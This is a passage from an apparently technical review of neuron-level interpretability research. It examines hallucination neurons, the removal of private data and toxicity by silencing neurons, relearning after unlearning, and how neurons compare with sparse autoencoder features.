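
An overlap of 0.47 means two lists of ten neurons share six or seven. Random lists from such a large pool would almost never share any, so the search finds something real, but about a third of each list changes with the sample. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found almost the same average overlap (0.467) in five models when they refitted their classifiers with different random seeds.

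The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. One neuron in layer 16 appeared for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, which makes it the most promising candidate. But MedGemma is a further-trained version of Gemma, so this is little evidence about other models.

The classifiers transferred better than the lists of selected neurons. The one trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the two datasets had no selected neurons in common. The one trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of only 0.646 on NQ-Open, and its yes-or-no decisions were no better than guessing. Still, the first result clearly shows detection without localisation, because classifiers that use entirely different neurons can detect false answers on the same dataset.

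### How close the replication is

Cavus and colleagues report better detection results than the original paper and say that the original figures came from a different model family. But the figures they quote, advantages over random neurons of 14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 percentage points, exactly match the original paper's results for Gemma-3-4B, so the model is the same. They also compare these differences in accuracy with differences between AUROC and 0.5, which are on another scale.

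The new classifier was less accurate than the original on TriviaQA and NQ-Open but more accurate on BioASQ. On TriviaQA, its accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was 71.2%, compared with 76.9% for the original. After training on TriviaQA alone, it scored 78.1% on BioASQ, compared with 71.0%, and 65.3% on NQ-Open, compared with 70.7%.

Two differences in method matter more. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that said "I don't know" ten times would therefore count as hallucinating, although declining to answer is the opposite of over-complying. Cavus and colleagues also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while the original study kept only those with positive weights, so the Cavus lists may include neurons that are more active on true answers.

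### Random neurons and unfamiliar subjects

Ten selected neurons do better than ten random ones, but this does not show that the other neurons lack the information. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested sets of many sizes on medical questions. They took activations from one layer in each of four models, just after the model had read the question. Selected neurons were clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. Random sets of about 300 neurons did as well as selected sets of the same size.

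In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons from a layer of 14,336 gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best selection. The gap was similarly small in the other three models. H-neurons may therefore be where a widespread signal is easiest to read.

The absolute scores need some caution because the researchers pooled four datasets of very different difficulty. Meditron-7B, for example, gave false answers to 74% of the questions in one set of medical exams but to only 5% in a set of automatically generated research questions. By the paper's counts, a classifier that recognised only which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for this model, close to the actual classifier's 0.80. When the researchers trained and tested the actual classifier on a single set of exam questions, its score fell to about 0.6. The signal is much more convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, because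 knowing the dataset would give only about 0.67 and the classifier scored at least 0.78 within each dataset.

Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers in six domains, including trivia, law and software vulnerabilities, and tested each classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. They concluded that models use different hallucination neurons for different kinds of knowledge.

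Task format could also explain this result. In three of the domains, the model had to label financial news as positive or not, an action as wrong or not, or code as vulnerable or not. Choosing the wrong label is an error, but hardly a hallucination. If one label was wrong more often than the other, a classifier could succeed by recognising which label the model was about to give. The pattern might be reversed in another domain, which would explain why one classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than guessing. The two domains that transferred best to each other, law and science, both used multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues had found much better transfer between datasets that all asked for short factual answers.

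### Does silencing them make a model more accurate?

If H-neurons cause false answers, silencing them should make answers more accurate. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 questions per condition, with five random seeds. The table shows the share of responses counted as correct.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-neurons silenced | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
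| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Silencing the H-neurons made both models slightly *less* accurate. The paper counts this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, because the difference from the unchanged model was statistically significant in both cases. But that test doesn't include the random neurons. On TriviaQA, silencing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and changing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as silencing the H-neurons lowered it.

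Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons simply promoted false answers, silencing and doubling should have had opposite effects. The small losses look more like the result of disturbing the model.

The result could fit over-compliance if silencing the neurons made a model decline more questions. Refusals counted as wrong, so accuracy would then fall even if the model gave fewer false answers. Separate counts of true answers, false answers and refusals would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only a combined figure. The researchers also did not test whether the intervention damaged other abilities.

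Two other attempts found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. Silencing them changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06, and neither change was statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering selected neurons changed the output by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random neurons. None of their 16 comparisons between targeted and control interventions was significant, although some of the tests included fewer than 50 false answers and could easily have missed an effect. Their interventions were also limited to one layer at a time, so intervening across several might work better.

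*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive result. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic papers and searched separately for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a citation. To make the selection less arbitrary, they combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the searches and had positive weights. Between 30 and 224 of about 1.8 million neurons passed this test, and none did when the labels were shuffled.

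The table shows each part's accuracy when the researchers silenced either the neurons for that part or an equal number of random ones. A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier.

| Part of the citation | Unchanged | Its own neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
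| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by more than six points, but years and venues got worse. The abstract's claim that silencing the neurons improves performance "across fields" is therefore too strong. Each condition had only about 100 citations, so six points is about six citations.

The comparison with random neurons is also hard to interpret. Silencing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.8 million should do almost nothing, yet it lowered title accuracy by 16 points. Even a tiny disturbance may change which papers the model cites, and it has memorized some papers better than others. If so, a six-point gain could come from the same variation.

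The neurons were not specific to their part of the citation either. Silencing the title neurons raised the accuracy of years by 6.0 points, while silencing the year neurons lowered it by 2.0. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four reduced the accuracy of titles to 4.7% and of author names to zero, and left every other part below 11%. The researchers considered the losses under amplification the clearest evidence that these neurons cause hallucination, but amplification may simply have broken the model, which got almost every part of the citation wrong.

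## Removing a concept: silencing, recovery and relearning

A model that has stopped producing something, such as a memorised phone number or insults to its users, can still have everything it needs to produce it again. If a few neurons were responsible, silencing them would be a quick way to stop the output, but it might not remove the underlying ability. Stopping an output still seems easier than making a model more truthful, which requires replacing false answers with better ones.

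### Four tests of removal

Four tests can help distinguish deletion from mere silence:

- *Output*: the model no longer produces the information on the prompts used to find the neurons.
- *Rewording*: it doesn't produce the information on other prompts either.
- *Readout*: researchers can no longer read the information from the model's internal activations.
- *Retraining*: brief further training doesn't bring the information back.

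Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the score of a memorised phone number, and the model writes the number whenever that score is above 1. An engineer could set A's output vector to zero, or train another neuron, B, to subtract 3 on the same prompt. Either change reduces the score to 0, so the model stops writing the number and passes the output test. But in the second case A still adds 3, so a researcher can still find the number by examining A. If later training on something else weakens B until it subtracts only 1, the score rises to 2 and the model writes the number again.

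If the information is gone, a readout should do about as well as guessing, neither better nor worse. A readout that gets only 20% of yes-or-no questions right shows that the information is still there, because reversing every answer would make 80% of them right. In the retraining test, the new training data may teach the information again. Researchers can avoid this by retraining on different material, or they can compare how quickly the model relearns the information with how quickly a model that never had it learns it from the same data.

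Many studies run only the output test. Dai and colleagues, for instance, judged their erasure of whole relations by the model's perplexity on prompts.

### Privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the search for knowledge neurons to memorised private text. They trained BERT-base on Enron emails made public during a legal investigation, then tried to remove 20 phone numbers, 20 names and 100 randomly chosen sentences from the model.

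A phone number consists of several tokens, so DEPN scores each neuron on the whole sequence. Like Dai and colleagues' method, it raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. At each step it calculates

p₁′/p₁ + p₂′/p₂ + …

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and pᵢ′ is its slope. Dividing by pᵢ makes relative changes count. A neuron that raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore scores about as highly as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, since either change doubles the probability of the whole number. Each private text then votes for neurons according to their scores, and DEPN silences those with the most votes. For the 20 phone numbers it silenced 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the model's total.

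The researchers measured how easy a number was to guess by its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true number)

An exposure of 10 means the model ranks the true number in the top 1/1,024 of all candidates, and each further point halves this fraction. Silencing the neurons lowered the average exposure from 15.74 (roughly the top 1/55,000) to 9.78 (the top 1/880). In a BERT model that had never seen the emails, the average was 1.58 (roughly the top third). Silencing made the numbers much harder to guess, but it removed only about 42% of the exposure that training on the emails had added.

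For numbers that occurred at least ten times in the emails, average exposure fell from 23.15 to 15.59. The paper counts a number as memorised if its exposure is above 15, so by this standard these numbers were, on average, still memorised after the treatment.

A comparison of search methods, with a slightly different starting value, raises doubts about how localised the numbers were.

| Neurons silenced | Exposure | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
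|---|---|---|
| None | 15.54 | 3.07 |
| Random | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| Chosen by Dai and colleagues' method | 10.75 | 3.10 |
| Chosen by DEPN | 9.78 | 3.11 |

Silencing random neurons achieved more than half of DEPN's reduction without measurably harming the model. Recalling a long number exactly may depend on so many neurons that almost any disturbance makes it harder.

DEPN also did poorly on the rewording test. In the training emails, the phone numbers in this experiment followed the words "Contact me at".

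| Prompt | Exposure before | Fall after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 2.75 |
| Contact me: | 12.50 | 2.82 |
| Call me at | 12.31 | 0.49 |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 0.45 |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 0.20 |

Exposure fell for every prompt, which the paper describes as robustness, but it fell by less than half a point when the wording changed by more than punctuation. That drop would barely have hindered an attacker who wrote "My phone number is". Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that erasing the neurons for one wording of a fact often leaves the model able to recall the fact from other wordings.

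For the other types of private text, the sentences became somewhat less predictable. Perplexity rose from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 10.05 in the model that had never seen the emails. The results for names are hard to interpret because the paper's formula averages the reciprocals of ranks and so cannot exceed 1, yet the reported values are 1.21 before silencing and 1.15 after.

Removing 20 phone numbers did little harm to the model's performance on other text, as measured by perplexity. But the researchers measured this only on Enron emails, so they could have missed damage to other kinds of text. The method also worked much less well when there were more secrets to remove.

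| Private texts | Neurons silenced | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

With 1,000 texts, exposure hardly changed, but perplexity rose by 24%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DEPN suits a small number of leaks. They did not run the readout or retraining tests.

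### Self-repair

Silencing part of a model can also have little effect because later layers compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* measured this self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

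For most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should have been at least as large if later layers relied on the ablated one. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing.

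An invented example shows how these two responses add up. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of "Paris", a later attention layer adds 0.5, and a late MLP block subtracts 1.0, for a total of 1.5. When a researcher ablates the first of these layers, the later attention layer adds 1.3 and the MLP block subtracts only 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The ablation therefore lowers the total by only 0.6, even though the ablated layer had been adding 2.0. The later layers have made up for 1.4 of the lost 2.0, or 70%, which is about the share the study found in the middle layers.

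The late MLP blocks may explain Balogh's surprising finding that silencing highly ranked neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small made correct answers *more* likely. Silencing would have this effect if those neurons suppress whichever answer is leading.

It isn't clear why a model would learn to repair itself. One earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it. The researchers speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour models that can work without them. They ablated whole layers, so ablating a few neurons could have an effect of quite a different size.

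Self-repair happens immediately, without any change to the weights. It can make a model fail the output test even if the silenced neurons helped produce the answer.

### Toxicity neurons and preference training

Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing the neurons that promote it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to distinguish toxic from harmless text. This gave them a direction for toxicity in the model's running state, and they selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with it. Many of these vectors promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms.

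To test whether the vectors affected toxicity, they subtracted one at a time from the model's final running state while it continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting one neuron's output vector reduced the average score from 0.453 to 0.305. This shows that the vector's direction promotes toxic words. However, subtracting the vector is a stronger intervention than silencing the neuron, because it changes the running state even when the neuron is inactive.

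The researchers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. DPO trains the model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other while discouraging large departures from the original model. Toxicity fell to 0.208. Yet the weights had hardly changed anywhere in the model, including the output vectors of the toxic neurons. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout.

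DPO changed how strongly the toxic neurons were activated. Suppose the match between the running state and a toxic neuron's input vector is 2 before training. Small changes in earlier layers then shift the running state enough to lower the match to -0.5. The neuron is now almost inactive, although its own weights are the same. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons. In a further experiment, a small change to the trained model raised its toxicity to 0.458, slightly above the original level, with almost no effect on perplexity. The model could therefore still produce toxic text as readily as before.

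This experiment did not measure how much of DPO's effect came from the toxic neurons becoming less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In the original models, they set selected neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did after DPO. They scored toxicity with a different tool, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

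| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original toxicity | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

A stricter selection kept only the 3 to 59 neurons per model that clearly favoured toxic words, and these explained between 0.4% and 19.7% of the reduction in toxicity from training. The toxic neurons do promote toxic text, but they account for only a small part of how training reduces it.

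The rest of the effect was spread across the network. DPO made between 52% and 58% of all neurons push less towards toxicity, and most of the others push slightly more towards it. Changing only the neurons that DPO had shifted away from toxicity reduced toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278, which was lower than after DPO in two models and slightly higher in the other two.

Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction in toxicity to four groups of neurons. They selected only neurons whose activations moved in the direction that reduces toxicity, then sorted them by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Two yes-or-no questions will sort almost any set of neurons into four groups, and the finding that each group's activations moved in the direction that reduces toxicity largely follows from how the neurons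 were selected.

Their better evidence comes from an intervention that didn't use the activations after DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, lowering or raising each neuron's contribution according to its output vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. In Llama, it also lowered a score for how well the model continued Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it only to 0.221. Still, these tiny changes to over half of the neurons reduced toxicity far more than large changes to the neurons that looked most toxic.

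### Pruned concepts that return

In these experiments the toxic neurons remained in place. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) instead pruned neurons by setting their weights to zero, then retrained the model to see whether the concept came back.

They used small models trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and mainly targeted the concept of location names. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their average activation on location names differed from that on other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the model on its original task. The table shows F1 scores for all types of name. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

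| | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The concept came back in different layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to location names (22%). After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 of 6 had the largest share (20%). In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

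The paper reports a similar move to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but the figures conflict. The last layer of the original model has 25.8% of the location neurons in one table and 7.0% in another.

Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most strongly to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so the neuron had become polysemantic. Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new concepts only tend to be related. The neuron's number implies that each layer has 768 units, so these are probably coordinates of the running state rather than MLP neurons.

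The recovery does not show that the pruned model had kept the concept, because the model could have relearned it from the labelled location names in the retraining data. Two epochs is also not especially fast, since the models' original training for this task took only three. A fair comparison would measure how quickly an equally damaged model learns a concept it never had.

It is also doubtful that the pruning removed location names in particular. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by 94.9% on locations and by 96% on all names together. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons did much less harm than pruning random ones. The study does show that a list of pruned neurons can quickly go out of date. Anyone who removes a concept and then continues to train the model has to search for it again in all layers.

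### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to forget chosen information while keeping the rest. Most change weights throughout the model, but researchers can examine neurons afterwards to see what the training did. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied toxicity) did this for facts about celebrities in two 3-billion-parameter models.

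They gave each neuron an attribution score by multiplying its activation by the slope of the forgotten answer's probability. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores oppose it. If a method erases a fact, the positive scores should shrink. With most methods, the negative scores grew more than the positive scores shrank. In the phone number example, these methods had mostly added neurons like B and left neurons like A in place.

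The paper calls the opposing units "spurious unlearning neurons", but it uses "neuron" broadly. It found them mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens a head attends to, so a search limited to MLP neurons would have missed most of them. The units seem to hide a fact by cutting the connections between tokens.

To prevent this, the researchers developed SSIUU, which penalizes strengthening negative scores. They compared it with six other methods by briefly retraining each model, either on some of the forgotten facts or on unrelated instructions. They then tested each model on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data, so it could not have learned the answers directly from that data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and gradient difference also trains it to keep other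 facts. DPO and NPO are based on preferences, RMU changes internal representations, and KLUE is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Other facts kept | Forgotten facts after related retraining | After unrelated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 81.5% | 31.6% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
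| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| KLUE | 81.7% | 57.1% | 28.3% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0% before retraining because the researchers had kept only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Each question had three options, so the accuracies in the last two columns could have risen to about 33% even if retraining had merely made the model guess at random. For Llama, unrelated retraining therefore provides no evidence of recovery with any method, although the paper concludes that knowledge returned in most models. The clearest exception was gradient ascent in the other model, Qwen 2.5, where accuracy reached 63.6%.

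Related retraining produced scores well above 33% with several methods. However, these tests may have had only about 20 questions, since many of the scores are exact multiples of 1/19 or 1/21. With so few questions, a score of 68% is good evidence of recovery, but 48% is not.

The results for invented authors are more convincing. The researchers taught Llama facts about these authors and then made it forget them. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, and unrelated answers scored about 20%. Before unlearning, the model scored 90.4%. Unlearning with DPO lowered the score to 19.6%, but related retraining raised it back to 87.4%. With RMU, retraining raised the score from 14.0% to 88.0%. SSIUU did best on this test but did not prevent recovery altogether, as the score still rose from 17.8% to 31.8%.

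*Erase or Hide?* also includes a readout test, which converts the running state at each layer into word probabilities and checks whether the correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. The paper describes this as excessive removal, but the model still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one and ranked the right one lower. Picking the less likely answer would therefore be correct about 80% of the time. SSIUU brought the correct answer's success rate close to 50%, as deletion should. A probe trained on the activations might still find information that this readout misses.

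More recent papers also treat recovery as an unsolved problem for unlearning in general. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) says that studies keep showing that current methods are fragile. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand why models recover forgotten knowledge so easily. The problem is most serious for models with public weights, because their developers can't control later training.

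### When silencing is enough

Silencing can still be useful when the aim is to make an output less common. For example, a model that produces toxic insults half as often is better, even if it can still produce every insult. Making the output less common is not enough for a leaked phone number, because one successful prompt can reveal it.

Silencing could serve as a temporary measure for a few leaks. DEPN needed less than 5% of the time spent training BERT on the emails. Differential privacy, an alternative, adds noise during training so that no single text has much influence. It protected phone numbers better, with an exposure of 3.12, but it took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training and raised perplexity to 5.43. It also has to be in place before training starts, whereas engineers can silence neurons as soon as they learn of a leak.

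Silencing neurons is safest when the developer runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let users retrain it. Users then can't undo the change through training, but they can still try other prompts. The developer would need to test many rewordings, add a filter that blocks the number, and repeat the tests after every update. If the law or a contract requires deletion, silencing a few neurons is not enough. The most reliable remedy is to remove the private text from the training data and train the model again.

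## Neurons compared with learned features and directions

Many of the failures described so far could have a common cause. If models store their features in superposition, neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis, and another unit might pass the tests that neurons fail.

Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to studying individual neurons. One is to train a second network that finds recurring patterns in a model's activations and treats each pattern as a feature. The other is to search for the combination of neurons, or direction, that carries a specific piece of information. Both have their own problems, and neurons have done better in recent comparisons than many researchers expected.

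### How a sparse autoencoder builds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

It then tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the rebuilt vector accurate while keeping most of the fⱼ at zero. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, an SAE could learn the directions of A, B and C. When the features occur one at a time, a researcher could then remove A without affecting B or C, which silencing either neuron could not do. A variant called a transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so it can replace the whole block.

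The rebuilt vector is never exact, and using it in place of the original makes the model perform worse. Sharkey and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 Small, a similar replacement reduced performance by 10% when the SAE had been trained on text for the task, and by 40% when it had been trained on general text. Some researchers add the missing part back as an "error node", which restores the model's behaviour but leaves part of the computation unexplained. Much of this missing part can be predicted from the original activations, so it isn't just noise.

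Sparsity can also change what features represent in unexpected ways. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces a feature for cats with separate ones for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant". But if the elephant direction includes a copy of the "begins with e" direction, the elephant feature alone gives the same result, and training favors this because fewer features are active. The "begins with e" feature then stays at zero on "elephant". A researcher who silenced it would find that the model could still identify the word's first letter, and might wrongly suspect a backup mechanism.

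The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. Each layer also needs its own SAE, typically with more parameters than the layer itself.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid these drawbacks because they are already part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons by using the wrong ones. Those comparisons set SAE features against the coordinates of an MLP block's output. Because the output has no privileged basis, Arora and colleagues used the hidden layer instead.

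They compared the units by building circuits. A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Let m be a score for the behaviour, and measure it in four conditions:

- m(all): the model is intact
- m(circuit): every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average
- m(rest): every unit inside the circuit is fixed at its average
- m(none): all units are fixed at their averages

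Two measures follow:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. For example, if the four scores are 4.5, 4.1, 0.7 and 0.5, faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.90, and completeness is 0.2/4.0, or 0.05. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether the set as a whole is necessary. If the circuit leaves out a backup mechanism, m(rest) stays high, which makes the completeness score too high.

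The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and m was the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The researchers used four sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. Circuits of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates that scored equally well. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

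With integrated gradients as the attribution method, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but a method called RelP closed the gap. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two matched sentences by a slope, which it calculates in a simplified copy of the model whose non-linear steps are frozen at their values for that text.

RelP needs one more correction because a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the running state. If the readings are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each reading by its slope gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24. RelP halves these contributions so that they add up to 12. The whole calculation takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients in the study.

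With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller.

This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can control one choice, but the 200 neurons don't produce agreement alone. The circuit's units were MLP neurons, so the attention heads apparently kept working throughout. The score also compares only two words, so it wouldn't reflect damage to the model's predictions of other words. The explanation can also be complicated even when the set of neurons is small. When the researchers removed connections as well, they had to keep about 100,000 of them, among 1,000 neurons, to reach 80% faithfulness.

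### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first infer that the state is Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. An earlier Anthropic study had found such steps in a different model by using features from cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several layers.

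In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. Using descriptions written by a language model, the researchers picked 23 of them by hand and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between -4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name for every group except "state", which never changed it. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

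One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect. Scaling it by a factor from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions of this type.

These results support the claim that the model represents the intermediate step in a few neurons. But the researchers chose the factor for each group separately, which makes an effect easier to find, and they chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions matched the expected steps. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Those neurons may well be necessary for the answer, so leaving them out makes the circuit look more specific than the one the method found.

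Individual neurons also have less clear meanings than the groups they belong to. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". In the agreement circuit, the neuron with the highest score at the last noun activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Addition is an even clearer example. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron whose attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.94. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should play no part in ordinary decimal addition, and found none. Yet the automatic description of the best neuron for answers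 ending in 1 is about the word "and" before lists, and a neuron for answers ending in 7 is described as responding to years such as 2017.

Both descriptions may be right, since a circuit test on sums wouldn't detect a role the neuron has only in other texts. In a set of 200 neurons, unrelated effects may also partly cancel out, as with the three neurons that together identified "social security". Faithfulness and completeness therefore support using small sets of neurons for a particular task, but they can't show that any neuron has a single meaning.

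Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and suggest better ways of grouping and describing them.

### Learned features that copy neurons

If neurons were poor units of analysis, transcoders, which are trained to find better ones, should mostly learn features that don't match neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron, and called them "neuron features". They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because the two can mean different things.

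In late layers, neuron features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In the largest Gemma model tested, with 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 37% of late-layer features and 83% of the activity in those layers. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the features that appeared in both. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

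| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

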